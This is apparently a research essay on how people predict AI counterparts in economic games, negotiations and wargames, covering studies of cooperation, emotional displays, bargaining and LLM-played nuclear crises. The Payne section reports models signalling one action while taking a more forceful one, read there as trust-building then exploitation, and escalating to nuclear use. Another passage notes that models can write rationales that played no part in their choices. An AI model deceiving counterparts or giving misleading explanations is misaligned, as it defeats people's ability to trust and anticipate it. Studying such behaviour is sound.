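Every pick from 0 to 49 beats the chatbots' 50 and wins the student the full £3. If the student picks 0, the target is 22.2, which is 22.2 away from the student's pick and 27.8 away from the chatbots'. If the student picks 49, the target is 33.1, which is 15.9 away from the student's pick and 16.9 away from the chatbots'. A pick x below 50 wins if the target is below the midpoint between x and 50, which is true whenever x > −10. A student could therefore win the same prize whether they expected brilliant, cooperative or random opponents.

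By the same formula, a pick of about 28.6 would have hit the target exactly. The students' average pick against people would therefore have been nearly perfect against the chatbots, and lowering it to 23 took them further from the target. They received no feedback until the end of the experiment, when they could see the results.

There are reasons to be cautious about the drop from 29 to 23. Students always played against people first, so some may have understood the game better by the time they played against the chatbots. When the researchers left out the one session that began with the matching game against people, the drop shrank to 4.1 points and could have been due to chance. The instructions also described the chatbots as "advanced", which could have encouraged low picks. The researchers paid students to forecast other students' picks in a two-player version but did not ask them to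 forecast the chatbots' picks, so what the students believed about the chatbots has to be inferred from their own picks and an unpaid written explanation.

The belief that a language model will reason its way to zero may be more accurate now. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, cites recent studies finding that more capable models reason towards the equilibrium and play less like people. Teo also tested a game in which players contribute to a common pot. People gave less as the game went on, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose, so a forecaster who expected a model to become less generous, as people do, would have been wrong there too.

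However, a strong reasoner should not always pick zero, because zero usually loses against people, who mostly stop reasoning early. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests whether models account for this by having them play against records of real human picks. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) gave models the same game but varied whether the prompt described their opponents as humans or other AI models. If a model adjusts to its opponents, someone forecasting its pick needs to know what the operator has told it about them. A student who picked zero against a chatbot in 2024 and picks it again today might be right the second time without having learned anything about either system.

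People do not always change their play when they hear that an opponent is an AI. In the game Colonel Blotto, players divide a limited force across several battlefields, and how well a division does depends heavily on the opponents' divisions. *Not Yet* (2026) reports a tournament in which people outperformed language models, many of which used simple, stereotyped divisions. When the researchers added the models' strategies to the pool of opponents, people seem to have treated them much like human strategies. This may be because a cleverer opponent would obviously go lower in the number game, while cleverness in Blotto does not imply any particular division.

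### Expecting cooperation and returning it

Someone who refuses to cooperate with an AI may expect it to cheat, or may expect it to cooperate and see a chance to take advantage. Only asking the player can show which. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) report nine online experiments in which participants played for money against either an anonymous human or an AI, knowing which it was. In most of the games, participants also predicted their partner's choice and rated their confidence in the prediction.

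In the Trust game, the first player can end the game at once with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player, who can then give both players 70 or keep 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. They get 70 each if both cooperate and 30 each if neither does, and a player who betrays a cooperative partner gets 100 while the partner gets nothing. Chicken is similar, except that both get nothing if neither cooperates. In Stag Hunt, a player earns less by betraying a cooperative partner, getting 50 points instead of 100.

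| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

Players expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game, and the small differences could all be due to chance. But when they could profit from a partner's cooperation, they took advantage of the AI more often than of a human. This is clearest in the Trust game, where the second player already knows that the partner has cooperated, so expectations cannot explain why 75% repaid a human's trust and only 34% repaid an AI's. In the Stag Hunt, few players gave up some of their own points to come out ahead of the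 AI, which counts against the idea that people mainly want to beat the machine.

In these experiments, the AI cooperated at the same rate as human players in the same role, so as second player in the Trust game it repaid trust about 75% of the time. Only 55% of first players predicted that it would. Since the AI's choice was in effect a random draw, their predictions would be right about 53% of the time (0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25), while always predicting cooperation would be right 75% of the time. Players were just as pessimistic about humans, so the error was not specific to AI. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the AI cooperated about half the time, so no mental model could have predicted its choices much better than chance.

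Participants in the first experiments read that the AI was being developed to reason like a human, which may have encouraged them to expect it to behave like one. Karpus and colleagues repeated two of the games without that description. Half of the new participants read that the AI earned money for an institution, and the other half read nothing about how it reasoned. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and both still exploited the AI in the Trust game.

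Guilt seems to be part of the explanation. In another game, players could betray a partner who had just taken a risk for them and had nothing extra to gain from it. Of those who reached this point, 43% treated a human partner fairly and 22% treated an AI partner fairly. Players who betrayed the AI felt much less guilty than those who betrayed a human. Earlier studies had similar findings, including *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) and *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015).

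Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) studied people playing repeatedly with a machine, and Karpus and colleagues summarise their finding as a collapse in cooperation once people know their partner is a machine. People could expect a machine to behave worse than a human, or they could equally expect the same behaviour and no longer mind exploiting it. A fall in cooperation is consistent with both explanations, and in repeated games players also have to consider how the partner will respond to a betrayal. An operator who hides that a negotiator is an AI may therefore get more cooperation from people without changing how accurately they predict its behaviour.

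The readiness to exploit AI also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the American players. As second players in the Trust game, 56% of the Japanese participants returned an AI's trust, against 34% of the Americans. Among players who exploited the AI, the Japanese rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the Americans rated theirs at 0.7. The Japanese players treated the AI better even though they were, if anything, less optimistic that it would cooperate. In the Trust game, 70% of second players in Japan expected it to cooperate, compared with 83% in the United States, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the Japanese players who expected cooperation were less confident about it than their American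 counterparts. The Japanese sample was too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit AI there as well.

### Reading aims from displayed emotions

Some AI counterparts have a face, and many more can write that they are pleased or sorry. Gratch and de Melo argue that people infer aims from such displays through *reverse appraisal*: the observer works out what the other party must want for an event to cause the emotion it shows. A partner that smiles after both sides have cooperated seems to want cooperation, unlike one that smiles after taking everything.

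de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, tested this with 40 people who played 25 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against Ethan, a computer-animated character. One version of Ethan showed joy when both cooperated and regret after exploiting the player. The other showed regret when both cooperated and joy after exploiting the player. Players cooperated in 44.6% of rounds with the first Ethan and 23.8% with the second.

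Both Ethans defected in the first round and then copied whatever the player had done in the round before. A player who ignored the face and expected Ethan to repeat the player's own last move would have been right in every round after the first. The face therefore gave no extra help in predicting Ethan's moves, though it changed how people played. Players could see that Ethan was animated, but they could still have thought that either a person or a program was choosing its moves, and the researchers did not compare the two.

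In a second experiment, people imagined a round with Ethan, watched his reaction and rated how likely he was to cooperate in future. Sometimes he smiled or looked regretful, and sometimes he gave the same information in words, such as "I like this outcome". His words affected the ratings much as his facial expressions did. This suggests that a chatbot can influence such forecasts without a face. For example, an AI buyer might do so by writing that it is delighted with a fair split. Because the game was imagined, the experiment could not test whether people's forecasts were right.

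*A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) describes how such inferences might work. It contrasts two ways of predicting an action. A *rule-based* forecaster learns what the other party does in each situation, which takes many observations and helps little in a new situation. A *mentalist* forecaster reasons from the other party's values, in effect taking the intentional stance. This takes fewer observations and carries over to new situations, provided the other party acts on stable values.

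In their model, the thing to infer is how much weight the other party gives to its partner's payoff. They express this as an angle θ:

value of an outcome = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff

At 0° only the party's own payoff counts, and at 45° both payoffs count equally. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, exploiting the partner is worth 100 at 0° and mutual cooperation only 70. At 45°, exploiting is worth about 71 and mutual cooperation about 99. A smile after mutual cooperation is therefore more likely from a party near 45°. After each round, the model shifts probability towards the angles that best fit both the move and the emotion.

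Terada and colleagues compared the model with data from 711 people who had played 20 rounds against a counterpart with programmed moves and emotions. The model's estimates correlated with people's final ratings of the counterpart at 0.36, so they explain about 13% of the variation. This is some evidence that people reason roughly as the model does, but most of their judgement remains unexplained. The comparison also doesn't test whether people's opinions were accurate. Researchers had paired generous and exploitative strategies with friendly and hostile displays in every combination. In the model, friendly displays made even an exploitative counterpart look more considerate than it was.

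A partner's moves may still influence people's actions more than its expressions do. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotions* describes another repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the partner's expressions strongly affected how players felt, while its past decisions strongly affected what they did. Expressions can still be useful when they reflect the AI's actual goals. Keskin, Buzcu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation*, review an experiment by Sato, Terada and Gratch (2023) in which people watched an AI's emotional reactions before bargaining with it, used them to work out its hidden preferences, and then found deals that served both sides well. Those reactions depended on the AI's actual payoffs, whereas Ethan's depended on which version the player happened to get. A smile looks the same in either case,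 so before using it to predict what an AI will do, a person needs some reason to think that it depends on the same goals as the AI's moves.

### What offers, warmth and timing reveal

Negotiators get more evidence than players of simple games, since every offer and reply carries some information about what the other side wants. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which three players trade coloured chips. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player privately values a blue chip at somewhere between $0.10 and $1.00. Suppose an opponent accepts every profitable trade and no others. If it agrees to give one green chip for one blue, it must value a blue chip at more than $0.50. If it then refuses to give three green chips for two blue, it must value a blue chip at less than $0.75, which narrows the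 possible range from 90 cents to 25.

The researchers programmed Bayesian agents to reason like this, and groups of them captured up to 80% of the possible gains from trade. In the version with three colours, groups of people captured 59% and groups of GPT-4o agents 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, and others often turned them down. The language models instead made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted.

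The chip calculation is based on the assumption that people refuse offers only when accepting would leave them worse off, but people also refuse offers they find unfair. A generous opening offer may be a sign of weakness in a human seller, but a language model may bargain that way with everyone. Qian and colleagues never mixed people and AI in one group, so nobody in their study had to predict an AI. Still, their results give reason to expect that someone who models an AI negotiator on a human one will misread its concessions. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may be less generous.

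*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same game, let 243 people get help from an AI. It reports that when players could hand their turns over to the AI, its offers raised the gains of players who were not using it by 21.6%, even though it was working for the other side. A player who treated every AI offer as a trap would have lost money in this game. However, the AI was a helper with its own instructions, and a different operator could write harsher ones.

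Warmth is an even less reliable signal of willingness to concede. People find it hard to be very warm and very assertive at once, so a friendly human negotiator is often more willing to concede. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) points out that developers can set an AI's warmth and dominance separately, and that an AI can stay warm when the other side is hostile. An AI buyer can therefore be charming in every message and never raise its offer. The paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiment. It describes the evidence as mixed on whether people respond to warmth from an AI as they do to warmth from a human.

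The timing of concessions can also mislead people. Keskin and colleagues had 66 people negotiate with a humanoid robot. The robot set its demands by combining a schedule of concessions that depended only on the time left with a response to the participant's offers and facial expressions. The schedule had a weight of t², where t is the share of the time that had passed, and the response had a weight of 1 − t². Halfway through, the schedule counted for 25% of the robot's target, and with a tenth of the time left it counted for 81%. Participants who won a late concession might well have credited their last argument, when the robot was mostly following its schedule.

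The robot also read people's faces, and a happier expression encouraged it to hold its position. When it adapted its reading to the individual participant, it got better deals and participants conceded more. Participants rated how well the robot seemed to understand their preferences and feelings, but did not forecast its offers. A person negotiating with such a system is also being modeled by it, and looking pleased with an offer might lead to a worse deal for them.

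An AI counterpart's preferences are harder to infer when there are more issues to negotiate. In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 people negotiate as tenants with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, each with seven options. Three issues allow 343 possible contracts, and seven allow 823,543. Tenants saw only their own payoffs. On utilities, for example, a fully inclusive contract was worth 110 points to the tenant and 20 to the landlord, while a slightly less generous one was worth 100 and 35. By giving up 10 points, a tenant would have gained the landlord 15 and might have got a better deal on another issue in return, but only a tenant who had worked out the landlord's preferences could know that.

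Tenants' results held steady up to three issues and then fell sharply. A display that updated an estimate of which contracts the landlord was likely to accept largely prevented the fall. It may have improved tenants' forecasts or made forecasting unnecessary. The study cannot separate these explanations because it measured tenants' confidence that they had reached the best possible outcome, not their predictions of the landlord's replies. It also had no human landlord for comparison, so the difficulty may come from the number of issues and not from the AI.

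Experience changes how people bargain, which is separate from how well they predict an AI's moves. In Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018), *Welcome to the Real World*, people's willingness to use deception changed after they had actually negotiated, and according to the title, the agent's strategy increased it. USC Viterbi's *When Bots Do the Negotiating* (2020) describes later studies from the same research group, in which people's prior negotiating experience affected which deceptive tactics they would accept. Having a virtual agent negotiate for them also made people more comfortable with tactics they would normally avoid. Someone who bargains harder after a few sessions may have learned how the AI behaves, or only what they can get away with. To tell which, researchers would need to have them predict the AI's moves before and after the sessions.

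### How much two concessions reveal

An invented example shows how much a forecast can depend on which types of counterpart a person has considered. Someone about to negotiate with an unfamiliar AI considers three types. A conceder gives ground in most rounds, a fixed negotiator almost never does, and a mirroring one responds to the person's own concessions. The person gives each type a starting probability, or *prior*, and a chance of conceding in any round. The mirroring type's chance depends on how often the person concedes, which here is in some rounds but not all.

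The AI then concedes twice. By Bayes' rule, each type's updated probability is its prior times the chance that this type would have conceded twice, divided by the sum of these products across all types so that the results add up to 1.

| Type | Prior | Chance of conceding each round | Prior × chance of two concessions | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceder | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.256 | 0.834 |
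| Fixed | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Mirroring | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.307 | 1.000 |

The two concessions have raised the person's estimated probability of another concession from 0.47 before the negotiation started to 0.73 (0.834 × 0.8 + 0.010 × 0.1 + 0.156 × 0.4).

Now suppose the person had also considered a fourth type, which concedes with probability 0.8 in each of the first two rounds and 0.1 in each round after that. This pattern need not be a trick, since a buyer that starts close to its spending limit would behave in much the same way. The person moves 0.1 of the prior from the conceder to this type and changes nothing else. After two concessions, the conceder has a probability of 0.625 and the new type 0.208, and the forecast probability of a third concession is only 0.58.

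| Forecast of a concession in | With three types | With four types |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Round 2, after one concession | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Round 3, after two concessions | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Round 4, if the AI holds in round 3 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

The two forecasters agree for two rounds, and both gave the same probability, 0.307, to what they have seen. Studying those two concessions more closely will not show which forecaster is right about the third, because they differ only in what they thought possible beforehand. Settling the disagreement requires other information, such as earlier negotiations with the same system that lasted longer.

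If the fourth type makes up a tenth of such counterparts, the true chance of a third concession is 0.58. The person who forecasts 0.73 can then expect a Brier score of about 0.264 on this round, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying 50%, even though their arithmetic was correct and the evidence seemed to support them. The person who considers all four types forecasts 0.58 and can expect 0.243. But if no counterparts of the fourth type exist, the true chance is 0.73, and the person who forecasts 0.58 can expect a score 0.021 worse than the person who forecasts 0.73.

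## Anticipating an AI player in a wargame

In a wargame, people play governments or commanders in an invented crisis and make decisions turn by turn. Some wargames train the players, and others help researchers answer a question. Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games are especially useful for studying nuclear war, because there has never been one between states to observe.

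An AI that plays a state in a crisis is probably harder to forecast than the AI buyer in the property sale, because a state has far more options and can use several at once. Wargames involving AI come in three easily confused designs, and only one of them has a person play against an actual AI opponent.

| Design | What researchers observe | What it can show about human forecasting |
|---|---|---|
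| People play against an AI | How people respond to an AI's actual moves | How well people predict the AI, if they write down predictions |
| People play against a scripted rival that supposedly uses AI | What people do when they hear different things about the rival's AI | How beliefs about AI change people's choices, but not whether people can predict an AI |
| AI models play each other | How the models behave | Nothing directly, though the results may give a forecaster a starting estimate |

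### Fifteen officers against a ChatGPT-run Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game run by the National Security Institute at George Mason University in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. In each of the five turns, the NATO players had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority, and ChatGPT produced a single Russian decision that could combine several actions.

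The institute prompted ChatGPT to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of institutions such as the defence ministry, and a penalty for escalation. The penalty was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

When Norway tried to board and inspect the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged media footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ordered deniable underwater operations. Some of the attachés then wanted to keep up the pressure, while others urged restraint. Both the players and outside experts on Russia found the AI's behaviour coherent from turn to turn and recognised the style of pressure, which stayed just short of open conflict.

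Players also noticed that ChatGPT kept up the pressure whatever NATO did, and that its behaviour sometimes seemed "pre-determined". The prompt did contain rules for reacting to NATO, such as adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight if NATO used force, but these adjustments were too small to make a visible difference. A player who noticed the pattern could probably have anticipated ChatGPT's moves fairly well with the simple rule "more pressure, one step up, whatever we do".

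The same players said they could not interpret Russia's intent. They could still find its pressure predictable, because a person can often predict an action without knowing the aim behind it. ChatGPT proposed a UN-hosted conference on the Arctic environment, which did not seem to serve any particular Russian goal. Wolfe thinks ChatGPT may have included it just to make the package of moves look complete. If ChatGPT had no steady goal, players who kept searching for one would have done better to extrapolate from its earlier moves.

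### Why the short rationales did not help

Each turn, the prompt required ChatGPT to write a two- or three-sentence "strategic rationale" and a one-line summary of each institution's position. According to Wolfe, the rationales tended to describe what a move accomplished rather than why ChatGPT had chosen it over the alternatives.

Suppose a rationale had read, "The oil export ban raises the cost of NATO's inspection while avoiding direct conflict." That would be equally consistent with Russia lifting the ban once the inspectors leave and with Russia cutting gas exports next. To forecast the next move, a player needs to know which option came second, why it was rejected, and what final outcome Russia is working towards, because these show what would change the decision. The AI was not prompted to give any of this information.

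Wolfe recommends that future prompts require a fuller "decision audit" each turn, listing the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. This would give the organisers a record to compare with later moves. However, a language model can write a convincing list of rejected options that played no part in its choice, a problem researchers have studied in experiments on self-explanations. A player who reads the audit during the game also gets information no real adversary would hand over. If the aim is to practise dealing with an opaque counterpart, the organisers should withhold the audit until the game ends.

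### Why realism is a different question

After the game, the attachés and four outside experts judged whether ChatGPT had behaved plausibly as Russia, comparing it with the real Russian government. A forecaster has to predict beforehand what ChatGPT itself will do.

An AI can be unrealistic and still be easy to predict. The experts noted that real Russian leaders are more volatile, and that ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move. Someone who relied on long experience of the Kremlin might have expected outbursts that never came. ChatGPT's lack of realism probably made it more predictable in this respect. Wolfe partly attributes this to the escalation penalty, which rewarded caution, so a player who knew about the penalty might have forecast ChatGPT's moves better than the Russia experts.

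Hindsight can also make an AI's moves seem more predictable than they were. A player who has seen Russia respond to a boarding with a UN protest and an oil embargo can easily think that this is just what Russia would do, though the same player might have given that combination a 10% chance an hour earlier. The institute recorded every move by both sides, but Wolfe reports no predictions to compare with them. The game therefore shows that an AI can put experienced officers under pressure and divide them, but not how well they anticipated its moves.

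### A scripted rival with unknown AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, studied how people act when they know little about a rival's AI. Its paper *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises, held in 2023, with 29 people who had at least ten years of national security experience. They played Green State, which had to defend its ally Orange State against a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. CSIS had scripted Purple State to escalate in every round but did not tell the players.

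CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups with almost identical briefings. One group's intelligence estimate described Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple had AI, but not how far Purple had integrated it into its decision-making. Because Purple behaved the same way towards both groups, any difference between the groups should come from the briefing or from chance.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were. More than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds.

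CSIS also reports that the group without information made more diplomatic outreach, to reduce their uncertainty about Purple's AI. The evidence for this seems to come mainly from the players' discussions. This group chose the mildest options, which were mostly diplomatic and intelligence activities, only four times, against ten for the informed group. It chose mid-range options more often (23 times against 14), which CSIS interprets as a way of probing Purple's capabilities and resolve. The discussions alone could have suggested that uncertainty made these players gentler.

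In the second round, Purple launched limited missile strikes, and players had to decide which part of Purple's military network to attack. Informed players talked about targeting the systems that support decisions, to slow the crisis down and give humans time to respond. Uninformed players leaned towards hitting weapons, since they could not tell how Purple made its decisions. This is sensible when an opponent is hard to predict, because destroying a missile launcher helps regardless of what the opponent was planning. However, the difference in targets was not statistically significant.

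The one significant difference came in the third round, after Purple had launched conventional strikes across the region. The informed group favoured limited strikes in return, while the uninformed group chose a stronger conventional response and defended it as "escalating to de-escalate". The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

These results are weak evidence, partly because each group had only about 14 or 15 people. If 30% of one group and 60% of the other favoured some option, a standard test on groups this small would miss the difference more than half the time. The null result in the first round is therefore poor evidence that information about a rival's AI makes no difference to strategy. The third-round result could be due to chance, because CSIS reports six such comparisons. Even if the briefing had no effect, six independent tests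 at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about a quarter of the time. Players also talked in their groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed several votes. CSIS says the study needs more observations and a wider range of players.

The risk ratings were the closest thing to forecasts in the game. Players rated their own response on a scale from 1 (no risk of escalation) to 6 (a risk of large-scale nuclear attack on civilians). But Purple was going to escalate whatever they did, so players who expected restraint to calm it and players who expected force to deter it were both wrong. No AI was choosing Purple's moves, so these were not errors in predicting an AI. A future version of the game could study forecasting by asking both groups to give a probability for Purple's next move. Researchers could then see whether the briefing changed players' predictions or only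 their confidence.

### Autonomy settings as signals

RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the researcher Yuna Wong, describes a wargame run by the research organisation in which every side had autonomous weapons. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. Each human player had to anticipate both the other side's leaders and its machines.

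RAND reports that players began setting their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. A commander who lets weapons fire without human approval has less room to back down, so the other side has more reason to take the threat seriously.

The signal also makes the sender's own forces harder to forecast, because a weapon that waits for permission may respond to an approaching ship differently from one that does not. In RAND's game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, in ways that Wong said humans "didn't expect and couldn't manage". The players had at first destroyed only machines, and the first human deaths changed the course of the game.

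In an exploratory game like this one, the machines' behavior depends on the designers' assumptions about them, so the game is better evidence of how people use and misjudge autonomy than of how often real weapons would escalate. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. If so, when a commander pulls ships back as a peace gesture, an automated system on the other side may not treat it as one.

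### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used no human players. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action and stated its confidence. It then chose an action and a public signal of its intentions, which did not have to match. The opponent made its own choices at the same time. The models picked their actions from 30 verbal descriptions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each description a number that the models could not see. A full-scale conventional assault is 80, the first actual use of a nuclear weapon is 450, and strategic nuclear war is 1,000.

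The table shows how often each model's action was within 50 points of what it had signalled on this scale, and how forceful its actions were on average with and without a deadline.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 183 | 180 |
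| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 78 | 200 |

Expecting the model to do what it announced would therefore have been a decent baseline rule for GPT-5.2 and Claude but a poor one for Gemini. However, the 50-point margin is more lenient in some parts of the scale than in others. Ten of the eleven conventional options lie within 50 points of "Escalated Border Actions", at 60, so a model could announce border skirmishes, launch an all-out conventional war and still count as a match. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring options are at least 75 points apart, so a difference of even one step within that range counts as a mismatch.

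This matters for the paper's claim about deception. Claude matched its signals in 84% of its low-level actions but only 27% of its mid-level ones, and in 70% of the mid-level ones it went further than it had announced. Payne sees a cunning strategy of building trust through low-level actions and then exploiting it. This may be partly right, and some of Claude's written reasoning supports it. But some of the drop could come from the stricter margin higher up the scale. Sorting turns by how forceful the action was also tends to put turns where Claude exceeded its signal in the higher groups. An opponent hears the signal first, so they need to know how often Claude goes further after a given signal.

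### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline, apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, though half of them ended well before the deadline. Payne's match rates combine all 21 games, so they do not show whether models kept their word less often under a deadline. By other measures, GPT-5.2 changed a lot. It lost all four of its games against other models without deadlines, but won six of eight with them. Its average action more than doubled in force under deadlines, while Claude's and Gemini's barely changed. Opponents rated its resolve, meaning its tendency to follow through on its stated goals, as "highly credible" 43% of the time without a deadline and 67% with one.

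One game against Gemini shows how this could mislead a forecaster. GPT-5.2 was restrained for most of the game. In turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat but carried out only conventional operations. In turn 19, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would make an all-out conventional effort, worth 100 points. GPT-5.2 instead chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, worth 725, and a random accident built into the game turned this into strategic nuclear war.

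*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a shorter article about the results, says that opponents "never saw it coming". The paper describes GPT-5.2 as having weaponised its reputation. But GPT-5.2's signal in turn 19 was also 725, so it announced exactly what it then chose to do. It may have been planning a surprise all along, or just responded to being behind with almost no time left. In either case, Gemini made the mistake of treating 18 turns of restraint as a fixed trait, when they were evidence only of how GPT-5.2 behaves with plenty of turns left.

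The deadline itself may not have caused the change, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models read in their briefing that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that "all options must be considered" to avoid the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a contest over mining rights, where the briefing contained no such encouragement but the winner took everything at turn 15. The deadline is therefore a plausible cause, but the winner-takes-all rule could be another.

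Payne's study is unusual in recording the forecasts themselves. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. Claude was within 50 points 66% of the time, but that is hard to judge without a baseline. A forecaster who always predicted border skirmishes would have been within 50 points of nearly every conventional move.

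Forecasting only the most likely action can also hide good judgment. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might mask a real strike, but then predicted a threat rather than a strike. Payne treats this as a failure to act on a warning. But a forecaster who gave a strike a 30% chance would have been right to predict something more likely, and could still have prepared for a strike.

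### Where the escalation comes from

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and none chose any of the eight options for giving ground. This might suggest another baseline rule, that an AI leader in a crisis will escalate. Earlier research partly supports it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera et al. in which all five models tested showed escalation, and a 2025 study by Xu et al. with similar results for twelve newer models.

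However, comparisons with people have produced mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated AI players in a fictional US-China crisis, and Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive. But in a Taiwan Strait game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the AI's recommendations were more reactive and defensive than the decisions of the human team, which threatened force and launched cyberattacks.

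In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute and expected them to escalate. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations. Up to this point, the players had set their own goals. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

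League and Dawson suggest that the goals written into a game may cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie favour the training text as the explanation, since writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down or accepting defeat. Both could be right if models learn methods of escalation from the text and the goal determines whether they use them. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot settle the question. Their players also wrote their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

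The AI's goal looks like the first thing for a forecaster to find out. In League and Dawson's game, one instruction seems to have made more difference than a new arsenal. Someone facing another government's AI probably wouldn't see such an instruction, so they would have to consider several possible goals, like the types of negotiator in the earlier example.

AI players can also ignore the current state of the game. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The historical record would have been a better guide to that move than any reasoning about France's interests. But the same model might stop following history in a crisis with no precedent, and nobody yet knows which situations would cause that change.

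Panda and Reddie argue that games between models provide data on models, not on the people who still make decisions about nuclear war. League and Dawson agree but think the data matters more, because people and AI may make future decisions together. Either way, such games cannot measure how well people forecast an AI. A human forecaster can learn from them what a particular model did under particular instructions, which is useful if the next game is similar enough.

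### A wargame that could test forecasts

The Svalbard game would need only a few additions to become a test of forecasting. The most important is a sealed prediction from each player every turn. After NATO decides to board the platform, and before anyone sees Russia's reply, each attaché would privately answer a few fixed questions: whether armed vessels will block the inspection, whether Russia will restrict energy exports, and whether it will withdraw the platform. Answering privately stops the most senior person from setting everyone's forecast, and sealing the answers stops players from changing them in hindsight.

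The answers should be probabilities, so that the organisers can calculate Brier scores and check calibration. The organisers should also score a baseline rule, such as "Russia will do what it did last turn, plus one more thing," on the same questions.

The questions should be about the AI's orders, not their effects in the game. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that when language models run open-ended wargames, their words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens. A player could correctly predict that Russia would try to block the inspection but still be marked wrong because the referee decided the ships arrived late.

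The test also needs human opponents for comparison. If attachés correctly predict 60% of the AI's moves, they may have missed the rest because the AI behaves oddly or because any state is hard to forecast in a crisis. In the Trust game described earlier, people underestimated an AI's willingness to cooperate, but they underestimated other people's by about as much. So some groups should face a team of Russia experts who have the same briefing as the AI.

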